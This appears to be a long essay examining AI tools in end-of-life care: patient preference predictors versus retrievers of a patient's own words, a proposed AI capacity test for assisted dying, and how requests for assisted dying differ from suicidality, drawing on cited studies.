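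She illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. Suppose Alice told a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than such a life. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but it would leave out when she said this, whom she told and the long conversation around the remark. If Alice had never written about anything relevant, the P4 might still give the answer that she wants to stay on life support, and her family couldn't tell that this was a guess.

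In the most realistic case, the evidence of a patient's wishes is mixed. Alice, for example, spent years repeating her church's view that withdrawing life support is a sin, but recently told a friend that she doubts it. She hides this from her family because she fears their judgment. Fine-tuning favours what appears most often in the data, so the model would probably predict her old view. Developers could give more weight to private messages than to public posts, but that wouldn't help here because Alice expressed both views in private.

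Marchegiani proposes an alternative, a Patient Preference Retriever. It would search the patient's data for passages close in meaning to the doctor's question and show them word for word, with the date, source and a link. In her example, the family sees a 2021 email in which Alice says she wouldn't want to live on machines, and a 2020 message in which she says she doesn't want to leave her children. The family and clinicians then decide what the passages mean. If the search finds nothing, the system can report that.

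### The reply, and what survives it

*The Enduring Promise* appeared a month before Marchegiani's paper, so it answers earlier versions of her objections. Its strongest argument is that a P4 only has to improve on current practice, since nobody can be certain what an incapacitated patient would have wanted and surrogates are often wrong. A P4 could be especially useful for patients who have no surrogate, because otherwise nobody would contribute any information specific to them.

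Earp and colleagues also think that developers can control how much a model falls back on its general training, for example by changing how much of the model they adjust and for how long. They want to build a P4 to find out. They add that a P4 could give reasons for people to check, and imagine one citing a dated email in which a man says he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke.

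The last reply supports Marchegiani's position more than theirs. A model that has only been fine-tuned cannot reliably trace its answer to a particular email, and might invent one. To cite the email reliably, the system would have to search for it and show it, as her retriever does. So Marchegiani is right that where a patient has clearly said what she wants, the family should see the patient's own words.

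However, her claim that a prediction is unnecessary whenever there is evidence is too strong, because evidence can be informative without containing the answer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether models could predict individuals' moral choices about allocating kidneys. Simple models fitted to 20 of a person's choices predicted that person's other choices with about 82% accuracy when the person had to pick one patient. None of the 20 answers stated the new one, and a relative who read them might not have worked out how the person weighed the considerations. These choices were about strangers, so the result is only indirect evidence about people's own care.

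The same study is less encouraging for a P4 based on a language model. Showing language models the 20 examples improved their predictions little or not at all. The models were not fine-tuned, so the study doesn't test the P4, but it suggests that structured choices and a simple statistical method may work better than a language model that draws on someone's emails.

"Unhelpful" is also too strong for cases without personal evidence. If Helen had left no relevant messages and had no family, it would still help to know that 95% of people in her position would refuse a treatment. Marchegiani is right that a P4 would mislead if it presented this as Helen's own view. Labeling it as a prediction from other people's preferences would fix this and make the tool a PPP.

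The retriever's results would need interpretation too. In Marchegiani's example, the retriever lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life-sustaining treatment, and her remark that faith is a big part of her life as evidence for it. Neither inference is sound, because many people who register as donors would want every chance of recovery, and religious people disagree about life support. Sorting quotations into "for" and "against" already involves interpreting them. Showing them by date, with the surrounding conversation, would be safer.

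Privacy is a more serious problem. A search for Helen's views on ventilators could turn up an affair or a friend's illness. A P4 would reveal less because it doesn't quote its sources, but that also makes it harder to check. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the passages before the family sees them.

A sensible design would show what Helen wrote and then, if the family wanted it, give a separate probability and explain plainly what it was based on. It would also need to be quick enough to use. *Patient preference predictors revisited* criticises existing proposals for ignoring the setting and timing of decisions, and uses severe brain injury in intensive care as its example.

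### Preferences that change

Helen may have changed her mind since she wrote the emails. Prince and colleagues cite research in which only about 70% of patients' preferences for end-of-life care were stable over time. If that rate applied to Helen's decision, a system that perfectly reproduced her old answer might still be wrong almost a third of the time. Some of surrogates' apparent mistakes may also reflect patients' changing preferences, which makes the surrogates' record look less bad.

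Ahmad uses the term "frozen self" error for a system presenting a person's old values as current. He recommends dating every statement and letting patients update their records. This would help with Alice's church, but newer statements aren't always a better guide to what a patient wants. Helen might write something bleak during a bad week and think differently the next. Dated statements at least let her daughter see whether a remark was part of a lasting change.

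People are also poor at predicting how they would feel in a situation they have never experienced. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, point out that this makes predictors hard to test. If developers train and test a model on what healthy people think they would want, it can score well without predicting what anyone wants when ill.

Wilkinson and colleagues describe a possible answer called a digital life model. It would simulate how a patient's views might change, using evidence of how similar people's views changed in comparable situations. The proposal is mainly for people who can still decide, and nobody has shown that it works. They also recall Hannah Jones, a British girl who refused a heart transplant, later accepted one, and said at 18 that she was glad she had changed her mind. She could reconsider because she was conscious and people kept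 asking her.

More data can't settle which of an unconscious patient's preferences should count. If Helen had refused ventilation at 60 and a model predicted that she would have come to accept it by 76, her daughter would have to decide whether to follow that refusal or a change of mind that never happened. Under substituted judgement, she should choose what Helen would choose now, which gives some support to the prediction. But a hospital that followed it would override Helen's actual words with a simulation, and patients would have little reason to trust their own directives. A prediction should therefore not overrule a valid directive that clearly applies.

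### Whether a prediction respects autonomy

The philosopher Marco Annoni argues that respecting people's autonomy means acting on preferences they expressed through some act of self-determination, not just giving them the treatment they would have preferred. On this view, Helen doesn't make the decision even if the P4 predicts her preferences perfectly. Funer and Hempeler similarly argue that a prediction, unlike a directive, cannot authorise others to act for the patient.

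Earp and colleagues accept that autonomy is more than getting what one prefers, but think respect for it comes in degrees. If Helen can no longer decide and left no instructions, following her probable values respects her more than ignoring them. That seems right. Annoni shows why a prediction, which isn't an act of Helen's will, ranks below a directive. But a surrogate's guess isn't an act of her will either, and hospitals rely on such guesses every day.

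Patients could narrow the gap by authorising a predictor in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that people use their directives to say whether they would want a surrogate or a statistical prediction to guide their care. Helen could write that she wants her daughter to consult a predictor trained only on her interviews and to overrule it if it seems wrong. Using the predictor would then be Helen's decision, although the prediction itself would still be an inference. Many people might agree to this. In a survey of 1,169 people described by Refolo and colleagues, 78.9% would want doctors to use a predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% would not.

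Most surrogates are also in favour, but they want to stay in charge. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea. The other five said they decided by the patient's best interests, so a prediction of the patient's choice would not help them. Surrogates worried that predictors might be used by hospitals to deny expensive care, or might be biased against minority groups.

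No one knows whether a predictor would relieve the burden on families. Helen's daughter might be comforted if it agreed with her, but if it disagreed, she might feel she had to prove she knew her own mother. Earp and colleagues think such a disagreement could reveal that a surrogate is following her own wishes rather than the patient's, but admit it could also add to her stress. The Italian ethics committee worries that doctors would talk less with patients if software could work out their wishes later, and that would need testing too.

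Earp and colleagues agree with a critic that the model should predict what fits the patient's deeper values, even if fear would have led the patient to choose otherwise. For example, they would not withhold intravenous medicine from a patient who would have been too afraid of needles to consent. But researchers test predictors against the choices people say they would make, and some of those choices rest on mistakes. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* reports that older Swiss adults who overestimated people's chances of surviving CPR were more likely to want it. A predictor that corrected for such a mistake might serve patients better but score worse on the test. Using it would also mean assuming that software could judge Helen's values better than she did, which is a lot to assume when nobody can ask her whether it is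 right.

### Why a prediction cannot replace a request to die

If a prediction can support turning off Helen's breathing machine, someone might ask why it couldn't also support assisted dying for her. In both cases she would die, and the reason would be that she would have wanted it.

One difference is that the decision about the machine can't be avoided. While Helen is unconscious, doctors are treating her without her present consent, and continuing is as much a choice as stopping. The decision has to be based on whatever evidence there is, so a more accurate prediction helps. Nobody has to decide on assisted dying for a patient who hasn't asked for it. Doctors can keep her comfortable and continue or stop treatment by the usual standards.

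The other difference is the role of the patient's choice. Helen is entitled not to be given treatment she would refuse, and her surrogate can protect that entitlement when she can't. Assisted dying, as defined by laws such as Canada's, depends on the patient's request, which permits a doctor to do something that would otherwise be a serious crime. A prediction that Helen would have asked is evidence about her, but it isn't a request, just as strong evidence that someone would have agreed to marry doesn't make them married. This argument doesn't depend on the claim that ending a life is always morally worse than letting someone die.

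A patient who makes a request herself can hesitate, ask for better pain relief first, or withdraw the request at the last moment. A doctor can ask her whether anyone is pressuring her. A model cannot do any of this for her, and it might misclassify messages she wrote while depressed or suicidal as a settled wish.

A prediction that a patient would have requested assisted dying is also more likely to be wrong, because few patients would. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 incapacitated patients would have requested it, and a predictor is right about 95% of those who would and 95% of those who would not. It would correctly identify 95 people and wrongly identify 495, so about five out of six of the people it identified would not have asked.

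The hardest case for this view is a patient who made a written request before losing capacity, because Dutch law can accept such a request. Even then, the patient made the request herself, and the dispute is about whether it still holds. An AI might help to find the document, or show that she had repeated the request to friends over several years. If it found only that Helen had once told a friend she might ask for assisted dying someday, her daughter could reasonably take the remark as a sign that Helen would not want months on a breathing machine, but it would not authorise anyone to end Helen's life.

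## The case for AI that judges whether a person has the capacity to choose death

A request for assisted dying is valid only if the person making it has decision-making capacity, which clinicians currently assess. Philip Nitschke, an Australian doctor who founded the campaign group Exit International, wants software to assess it instead.

### A right for any adult of sound mind

Nitschke began campaigning for assisted dying in the 1990s, when Australia's Northern Territory briefly legalised it for terminally ill patients. He now believes that any adult of sound mind, ill or not, has a right to decide when and how to die. He argues that suicide is not a crime and sees no reason why helping with it should be. He told Euronews in January 2026 that doctors should not be "running around giving you permission or not to die", as Farrant reports in *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should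 decide*.

On this view, capacity is the only thing anyone needs to check, and Nitschke thinks psychiatrists check it badly. He said he had often seen a patient get "four different answers" from three psychiatrists. In proto.life's *Assisted Suicide, on Demand* (2022), he called the process arbitrary and said psychiatrists were full of intrinsic biases. He believes their preconceived ideas about dying affect their findings, and that AI could be more neutral.

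Nitschke's software is an avatar that talks with the person and assesses her capacity. If she passes, she has access for 24 hours to the Sarco, a device he designed for people who want to end their lives. After that, she must take the test again. He said early versions were working by January 2026, but nobody independent had validated them. For now, he hoped to use the software alongside psychiatric reviews. He accepted that it might be biased and said he had not found a single psychiatrist who liked the idea.

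The software was not used in the death that led to criminal proceedings in Switzerland. In September 2024, a 64-year-old American woman died in the canton of Schaffhausen, in the only known use of the device there. According to Futurism, Nitschke said that the AI test was not working at the time and that a Dutch psychiatrist had assessed her. Police arrested several people on suspicion of aiding and abetting suicide, and by January 2026 prosecutors had not decided whether to charge anyone.

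The Federal Supreme Court has since ruled on disputes over evidence. Swissinfo's *Journalist data can be used to investigate suspicious Swiss suicide* describes a ruling that let investigators examine the devices of a Dutch journalist, whom the court regarded as a suspect. In June 2026 the court overturned decisions that had denied prosecutors access to the phones and laptops of a lawyer and an assistant who had advised the organisation involved (TicinoNews' *Capsula Sarco, per il TF è possibile consultare i documenti legali* (2026)). A lower court then had to review the data, so the investigation was still open, but its outcome will not show whether software can judge capacity.

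### How far human assessors disagree

*Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric inpatients* reports close agreement between two interviewers who saw the same patients up to a week apart. Their kappa was 0.82, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each interviewer had found half the patients capable, they would have agreed on 50% of patients by chance, and a kappa of 0.82 would mean they agreed on 91%. Senior clinicians who read transcripts of the interviews also agreed closely.

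So assessors can be much more consistent than Nitschke suggests, but these ones had favourable conditions, because they used the same structured interview and were judging capacity to decide about treatment. Ordinary practice is less uniform, and *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* notes that doctors can differ widely in what they count as capacity in people with Alzheimer's disease. Capacity to choose assisted dying is probably even harder to judge. John Peteet, a psychiatrist at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, says in Psychiatric News' *Measuring Capacity in Cases of Physician-Assisted Dying* that determining it is more complex and nuanced than the usual capacity assessment.

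Some of the disagreement comes from assessors' views about assisted dying itself. The CLADD Research Group (2023), which studies complex life-and-death decisions, told a UK parliamentary committee that assessors tend to check capacity rigorously if they regard such a request as unusual and risky, and more lightly if they regard it as reasonable. The group warned that these assumptions may go unspoken. This supports Nitschke's complaint about bias, but it also creates a problem for his remedy. Two psychiatrists who notice the same things about Helen can still reach different verdicts because they apply different thresholds for capacity. Software needs a threshold too, and whoever builds it chooses that threshold for everyone who takes the test.

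A German case shows how much can depend on whether a person has the capacity to choose death. Prosecutors in Potsdam charged a 77-year-old doctor with manslaughter, alleging that a 39-year-old woman he helped to die could not freely form the wish to die. The doctor expected an acquittal, according to RTL's *Arzt steht wegen Sterbehilfe vor Gericht* (2026). The trial collapsed in August 2026, when a lay judge disclosed that she recognised the doctor as the man who had assisted her mother's death (Walsroder Zeitung's *Sterbehilfe-Prozess gegen Berliner Arzt Christoph Turowski (77) in Potsdam gescheitert* (2026)).

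### Whether machines agree any better

The closest published test of AI on capacity concerns guardianship, in which a court limits a person's legal power to run her own affairs. Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, used 234 cases that Turkish courts had referred to a hospital board of three specialists. They gave ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet a written summary of each case and the relevant law, and asked each model to choose among five outcomes.

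A month later, the models repeated 94% to 97% of their answers. Their agreement with the board was lower, with kappas between 0.60 and 0.73. The most accurate model matched the board in 86.3% of cases, while always recommending full guardianship would have matched it in 65.8%.

The errors were concentrated in borderline cases. For people who were old, disabled or seriously ill but might need only a more limited measure, the models matched the board about 30% of the time and mostly recommended full guardianship instead. Some of these errors arose because the summaries did not mention whether the person had asked for guardianship, which the law requires for this category. Aydogan and colleagues also suspect that the models gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had.

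The models also didn't interview anyone. Doctors had already examined each person and written down what mattered, which is much of the work of an assessment. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, which compares language models with a panel of physicians on 44 invented cases, has the same limitation. In one case, a 79-year-old man with chest pain is distressed but not confused, and refuses to go to hospital. An ambulance crew would ask him what he thinks will happen if he stays at home, which neither the models nor the physicians could do.

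Better evidence comes from a study of how models rate real interviews, though it concerns depression, not capacity. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 open models with different instructions and scoring methods to make 880 automated raters. Each rated the same 189 interviews, and Lin compared their ratings with the participants' own answers to a standard depression questionnaire.

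No participant got the same verdict from all 880 raters. Among the raters that ranked people reasonably well, two chosen at random disagreed on 40% of the participants. Two of the models were almost equally good at ranking people by severity, but one would have flagged 24 people in every 100 as probably depressed and the other 80. When Lin merely reversed the order of the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share flagged typically moved by 21 percentage points.

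When Lin used 40 participants' questionnaire answers to reset each rater's threshold, disagreement fell from 40% to 20%. Among 75 raters that met a stricter accuracy standard, it was only about 12%. These were fairly small models. Stronger ones may do better, but the larger models in the study ranked people more accurately without setting better thresholds.

A person who takes Nitschke's test twice might therefore get the same answer both times, but a different answer from another, equally reputable avatar. The consistency would come from everyone using one product. Sending every patient to the same psychiatrist would also end disagreement without showing that the psychiatrist is right. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automation, raised a related objection in 2021, when she told Euronews that technology "is never neutral" because people develop, test and use it.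 The developer of this test also campaigns for wider access to assisted dying.

An AI's modest tone would not be a reason to trust its judgments of capacity. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) compares models with physicians and psychologists on decisions about disability support. The models scored much higher than the experts on a questionnaire about intellectual humility (41 against 29 on average), but higher scores were not associated with more consistent decisions in either group.

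### What validation would require

To validate the avatar, researchers would need to compare its verdicts with ones they trust more. *Obstacles, Opportunities, and Ethical Considerations for Genomic Investigations of Individuals Continuously Hospitalized* lists three ways of measuring capacity to consent to research: scoring each ability separately, applying a cut-off to a rating scale, and asking an expert for a yes or no. These methods can give conflicting results, and no later event shows which was right, whereas a doctor who predicts survival eventually learns whether the prediction was correct.

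The most credible standard for testing the software is probably a panel of experienced assessors who each interview the person, read her records and reach a verdict without seeing the software's. Researchers should report the cases that split the panel separately, because treating the majority verdict as correct would hide the uncertainty. Nitschke's plan to run the software beside psychiatric reviews could provide useful data if the psychiatrists recorded their findings before seeing its verdict. Otherwise, automation bias could lead them to agree with it, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the software was accurate.

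The researchers would then have to count each kind of error separately. Suppose 1,000 people ask for assisted dying and 100 of them lack capacity. The table uses illustrative figures to compare two versions of the software that have the same overall accuracy.

| | Strict version | Lenient version |
|---|---|---|
| People with capacity whom it fails | 90 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| People without capacity whom it passes | 10 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
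| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

A company could truthfully advertise either version as 90% accurate, but the lenient one passes most of the people the test is meant to protect.

If the software wrongly fails someone, she can ask for another assessment while still receiving care. The harm is still serious, because she may suffer for weeks, or die or lose capacity before anyone corrects the mistake. If it wrongly passes someone, she may die because of a decision she was unable to make, and nobody can correct that. This is a strong reason to prefer the strict version, but it doesn't settle how strict to be, because a test that never wrongly passed anyone might have to fail nearly everyone. Moving from the lenient version to the strict one protects 70 people who lack capacity and turns away 70 more who have it.

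A developer who relied on users' feedback would also gradually make the test more lenient, because complaints would come from people it wrongly failed but not from those who had died after it wrongly passed them.

Showing that wrongful passes are rare takes a large study. If the software passed none of 300 people who lacked capacity, researchers could be about 95% confident that its true rate of wrongful passes was below 1%. They would need similar numbers for each group in which the software might fail differently:

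- A person with depression may understand every fact about her illness and reason coherently from the belief that nothing can help her, when that belief is a symptom.
- A person with early dementia may speak fluently and forget the explanation within minutes.
- A person under pressure from relatives may have full capacity. Even a perfect capacity test would pass her, so she needs a separate check that the choice is her own.

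The software's verdict should not affect what happens to anyone during this testing. Researchers could run it silently during assessments clinicians were already doing, including those for ordinary treatment, and use actors to simulate pressure.

### Rehearsed answers

Nitschke's first attempt at automating the task, according to Prospect, was a 1990s laptop program that asked patients three questions to assess their mental competence. Once people know the questions in a fixed interview, they can learn the answers, or a relative can teach them. A correct answer then shows that the person remembers what the interviewer wants to hear, which doesn't establish mental competence.

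Suppose the software asks Helen what palliative care could do for her. She may have learned to reply that it relieves breathlessness, while believing that it could never relieve hers. A doctor might discover this by asking what happened when she last tried it. Retakes also make a wrong pass more likely. If a person who lacks capacity has a 10% chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, she has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

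By contrast, CAMAP's *Capacity assessment* (2022), guidance from Canada's association of assisted-dying assessors and providers, explains that the conversation about how a patient came to her decision often provides ample evidence of what she understands. Such a conversation is harder to rehearse because each question depends on the last answer and the clinician can compare the patient's story with her medical record. People can also prepare for a psychiatrist, but two independent clinicians assess every Canadian patient, and they can ask different questions.

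A modern language model could also ask unscripted questions, so this objection rules out a fixed interview but not every AI interviewer. However, the more freely an avatar talks, the harder it is to validate, because each person gets a different test. A developer would have to show that the verdict didn't depend on which questions the avatar happened to ask.

Conversational AI may be more useful before a capacity assessment than during one. *RESPECT* describes a system that supports informed consent to research, where jargon often stops people from understanding what they are agreeing to. A similar system could explain Helen's options in plain words before her doctor assessed her, so that a poor explanation didn't make her seem to lack capacity.

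### Measuring capacity and deciding that it is enough

Nitschke's proposal combines two independent claims. One is that AI could measure capacity, which researchers can test. The other is that capacity alone should entitle an adult to help with dying, which is a moral claim that no validation study could support.

Someone could accept the first claim without the second. A Canadian doctor might welcome a well-tested capacity tool and still have to meet the law's other conditions. CAMAP's guidance quotes two of them: the patient must have learned what could relieve her suffering, including palliative care, and must expressly consent again immediately before receiving the drug. Someone else could accept only the second claim, believing that every capable adult has this right but that only a person can judge who is capable.

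The best argument for the second claim is consistency. A capable adult needs no good reason to refuse life-saving treatment, so it can seem arbitrary to ask for one when she wants help to die. But a refusal only requires others to leave her alone, whereas assistance requires them to take part in her death. They can reasonably ask whether her wish is settled, whether anyone is pressuring her and whether something else would help, and they can't answer these questions by establishing that she has capacity.

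The proposal is also in some tension with Nitschke's objection to doctors giving people permission to die. Under his plan people would still need permission, from software whose developer had decided what counts as a sound mind. If the right to die is as basic as he believes, he needs to explain why software should be able to block it. He could answer that some people who ask to die need protection, but he would then be accepting the main reason for having safeguards, and the dispute would be over which ones protect those people.

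The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Psychiatry and medically assisted dying* (2025) describes how assisted dying would change psychiatrists' work from trying to dissuade people who want to die by suicide to assessing them and confirming that they have capacity. Under a rule based on capacity alone, nobody would be responsible for trying to dissuade them. A physically healthy man in an acute crisis might understand what death means, reason clearly about it and state his choice without hesitation. He could pass a perfectly accurate capacity test even though he needed someone to stay with him that night, and with that help he might feel quite differently within days.

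## Whether a request for assisted dying can be told apart from suicidality

A capacity test cannot distinguish a request for assisted dying from suicidality, because a person in a suicidal crisis may pass it. People who think the two differ point to the circumstances of someone asking for assisted dying, who is already dying, has a settled wish, and has discussed it openly with doctors and family. Critics doubt that these circumstances show whether her wish is suicidal.

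### Choosing how to die

Assisted-dying organisations usually base the distinction on the patient's illness. Dignity in Dying, a British campaign group, says people who want an assisted death do not want to die, and quotes a patient who would choose life if she could. The American group Death with Dignity similarly describes patients as seeking dignity in a death that is already coming. *When death is desired*, an article for hospital psychiatrists, says that on this view patients are deciding how they die, not whether they die.

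The American Association of Suicidology, a suicide-prevention organization, made the most detailed case that the two differ. Its *Statement Clarifying the Distinction Between "Suicide" and "Physician Aid in Dying"*, which its board passed in 2017, lists 15 differences. Suicide ends a life that could have continued indefinitely, while assisted dying brings forward a death that is already near, by about 3.3 weeks on average in Dutch studies. A suicidal person typically feels isolated and sees no way out, and may act soon after deciding to. A dying patient has often grown closer to her family, and her doctor has to tell her about alternatives such as hospice care.

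Several of the 15 differences, such as waiting periods, witnesses and the wording of the death certificate, come from the law rather than the patient's state of mind. They describe people who have completed the process, so they do little to help judge someone who has just asked. The association accepts that some terminally ill people's requests may be closer to conventional suicide, and wants clinicians to screen these people out and treat them.

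Not Dead Yet's *Disability Activists Protest Policy Statement Issued by American Association of Suicidology* (2018) records activists' objections to the statement, which the association withdrew in early 2023. An opponent of assisted dying later cited the withdrawal as evidence that the association denied any difference. But MAiD in Canada's *How One False Claim About MAiD Took Six Months to Correct* (2026) reports that the association had retired the statement during a wider review and has since republished it. In July 2026 the association's chief executive told the newsletter, which is run by two nurses and is not neutral, that the association does not see assisted dying for terminally ill patients as a form of suicide. The association's current position page, *Medical Assistance in Dying*, still says that the two overlap by an "undetermined amount".

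Dignity in Dying goes further and considers "suicide" the wrong term even for dying people who end their own lives without medical help. On that view, the illness alone distinguishes these deaths from suicide, with or without an open process involving doctors. This would be a dangerous rule for a chatbot, because a terminally ill person who was alone and in immediate danger would not count as suicidal.

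### The case that they overlap

In its December 2025 *Position Statement on Assisted Suicide and Euthanasia*, the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) sees a strong potential for "overlap or equivalence" between suicide and assisted dying, especially when the patient is chronically ill but not near death. IASP argues that others can often ease the suffering that makes a person want to die, even if the illness cannot be cured. It wants everyone who expresses a wish to die to get help of the same quality, whether or not they qualify for assisted dying, and says that people working in suicide prevention should never treat any group as "better off dead".

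Researchers at King's College London and their collaborators make a more clinical argument in the paper *Suicide prevention in an assisted dying world*. In a summary of the paper, Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Suicide prevention and assisted dying* (2026), one of them writes that the group considers it clinically incorrect to say that terminally ill people are definitely not suicidal. Clinicians use essentially the same tools to identify suicidal thoughts and a wish to hasten death, and their first response to both is the same. The same researcher adds that suicide prevention in England and Wales makes no exception for terminal illness, and asks whether one could begin at diagnosis, with six months left, or with six days left.

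The definitions of the wish to hasten death and of suicide overlap too. Balaguer, Monforte-Royo and colleagues' *An International Consensus Definition of the Wish to Hasten Death* (2016) gives the definition an international panel agreed on. As *SAHD-10* quotes it, the wish is a reaction to suffering from which the patient "can see no way out" except an earlier death. The American association describes suicide in almost the same words.

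This is good evidence that the first few minutes of a conversation may not distinguish the two, but it does not show that they are the same. Different illnesses can cause the same fever, and a nurse may begin by treating them the same way. More specific questions can separate parts of the wish. *Beyond the surface*, a study of people with the nerve disease ALS, used a 20-item questionnaire to measure how much patients wanted death to come sooner, and a separate question about whether they could imagine ending their lives because of the disease. Someone might score high on one and low on the other. The researchers counted a questionnaire score as high if it was well above average, so the cutoff was a statistical convention.

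Not everyone who wants assisted dying to be available wants to die soon. In an abstract for the *40th Annual CAPO Conference*, Ubeira Amaral, Aguiar and colleagues argue that the wish to hasten death is distinct from the desire for assisted dying. Helen might want to know that she could ask for assisted dying if her breathlessness became unbearable, and still hope to live until spring.

The two associations disagree mainly about what suicide-prevention workers should do for a patient who meets the legal criteria. The American association says her choice "is not an appropriate target" for suicide prevention, whereas IASP would offer her the same help as anyone else. She can accept that help without giving up her request if it consists of an assessment and an offer of relief, but trying to stop every assisted death would conflict with laws that permit her to choose one.

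### How much depression explains

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of depression in patients with advanced cancer receiving palliative care*, pooled 29 studies with 6,054 patients. On questionnaires, 50.9% were depressed, though individual studies ranged from 10% to 88%. Doctors record depression far less often. *Clinical Depression in the Last Year in Life* cites a study of more than 27,000 people with advanced cancer in which only 4.3% had a diagnosis of depression in their last year of life.

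Neither figure is reliable. Some questionnaires count tiredness, poor appetite and bad sleep, which cancer can cause by itself, while doctors may mistake depression for ordinary sadness. *Delivering mental healthcare to patients with a depressive disorder* gives a range of 37% to 71% for depression in patients with advanced chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which Helen has. If Helen is awake all night because she can't breathe, a questionnaire may count this as a sign of depression. Her doctor may make the opposite mistake and miss real depression by assuming that anyone in her position would sleep badly.

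Depression makes a wish to die more likely. *Depression, Hopelessness, and Desire for Hastened Death in Terminally Ill Patients* (Breitbart, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2000) surveyed 92 patients with cancer. Charlotte Wilson Jones, a psychiatrist who works with dying patients, describes the results in *"Assisted dying" and the psychiatric reality of death* (2026). Among patients with major depression, 47% had a strong desire for a hastened death, compared with 12% of the others. Depression and hopelessness were the best predictors of this desire, and the study found no significant link between it and how much pain patients were in.

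But most of the patients were not depressed, so these percentages imply that about seven of the patients with a strong desire had major depression and about nine did not. The share was somewhat higher in a study of 200 terminally ill inpatients, where 17 had a serious and persistent desire to die and ten of those had a depressive disorder. In both studies, a clinician would often have been wrong to assume either that every such wish was a symptom of depression or that none was.

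A clinician also can't tell from depression alone whether a patient's choice is her own. Under the US laws the American association describes, depression disqualifies a patient only if it is influencing her decision. The clinician has to judge this by talking with her, and perhaps by treating the depression and asking her again.

### How far the wish changes, and what relieves it

Among the 200 inpatients, 44.5% had at least occasionally wished that death would come soon, but only 8.5% (17 patients) had a serious and persistent desire for it. The researchers could interview only six of those 17 again two weeks later, and the desire had weakened in four. *The state of transience, and its influence on the wish to die* gives similar ranges from other studies, 11% to 55% for an occasional wish and 8% to 17% for a more persistent one.

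Emanuel, Fairclough and Emanuel (2000) surveyed 988 terminally ill Americans twice. At first, 10.6% were seriously considering assisted dying for themselves. Within a few months, half of them had changed their minds, while others had begun to consider it. The odds of beginning to consider it were about five times as high for patients with depressive symptoms, and about two-thirds higher for those who were short of breath. Of the 256 patients who died during the study, one had an assisted death.

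Averages can hide these changes. Carver's *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill* describes a study of dying cancer patients in which the typical score for the will to live stayed stable, but individual scores varied widely, even over very short intervals. Anxiety and depression predicted the will to live earlier in the illness, and breathlessness did so closer to death. A patient can also want to die and to live at the same time, as *Withstanding ambivalence is of particular importance* points out.

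A wish that lasts through several conversations is therefore better evidence of a settled choice than one message, however clear. *Prevalence of Ethical Issues in Patients with Advanced Cancer*, for example, counted only wishes that patients had explained reflectively and repeatedly, and left out those that arose in a crisis or from major depression. This definition makes sense for a study, but it assumes that someone has already told the cases apart. Some patients will also die or lose capacity before anyone can see whether their wish lasts.

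What relieves the wish to die depends on its cause. *Physician-assisted suicide*, a 2006 review for UK doctors, says patients often ask for assisted dying because they are terrified of what is coming, and that the request usually disappears once someone addresses their fears and care needs. One patient was afraid that doctors would force her to have a feeding tube, a fear that a conversation could correct in minutes. The review also reports that antidepressants can ease a desire for death caused by major depression, even in terminally ill people.

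Wilson Jones says none of her own patients who wanted their lives to end still wanted to hasten death after getting appropriate support, though she does not claim this will always happen. This is encouraging, but her patients may not be typical, because people whose suffering can respond to psychiatric care are more likely to be referred to a psychiatrist. The 2006 review bases its claim about fears on individual cases, so it does not show how often requests disappear. Owen, Ruck Keene and Sleeman (2026), who are neutral on legalisation, say in *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill CLADD briefing June 2026* that palliative care can relieve a wish for a hastened death but that many people who might benefit do not get it. If nobody has tried to relieve the cause of such a wish, it can last for months without being settled.

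### Mental illness as the sole condition

A request for assisted dying is hardest to tell apart from suicidality when a mental illness is the only reason for it. The person is not dying, so she is not choosing between two ways of dying soon. Her wish to die may also be a symptom of the illness. *When death is desired* notes that a desire for death can be among the criteria for diagnosing depression. A doctor can confirm cancer with a scan and then ask what the patient wants, but in depression the wish to die may be part of the evidence for the diagnosis.

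According to IASP, research shows that nobody can predict which people with a mental illness will improve substantially, with or without treatment. IASP therefore opposes assisted dying for people whose suffering comes solely from mental illness. The American association's distinction is little help in these cases because most of its argument concerns people who are already dying. BioEdge's *Is suicide different from physician assisted death?* reports on a paper arguing that assisted dying for psychiatric reasons may be indistinguishable from suicide.

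Supporters of access answer that mental suffering can be as severe and lasting as physical suffering, and that a diagnosis does not by itself remove a person's capacity. Both points are true, but neither helps clinicians tell which patients would recover. Some supporters also argue that people who cannot have an assisted death may die by suicide. Yet even among people whose depression has resisted treatment, only about 0.5% die by suicide in a year, and clinicians cannot reliably predict which ones will.

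### Refusing treatment

Helen might decide to stop treatment. Most ethical traditions and legal systems distinguish this from both suicide and assisted dying. In a separate briefing on this distinction, Owen, Ruck Keene and Sleeman give the usual explanation that a patient who refuses treatment dies of her disease, whereas in an assisted death she dies of the substance she has taken.

However, causation alone cannot support the distinction. If an intruder switched off Helen's breathing machine, a court would not accept that her lungs had caused her death. The physical events may be identical when a doctor switches it off at her request. In a 1993 case, the English judge Lord Goff conceded that it may be difficult to describe such a step as an omission, but he treated stopping life support as no different from never starting it. The doctor's act differs from the intruder's because Helen has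 withdrawn her consent, and the doctor has no right to continue treatment without it.

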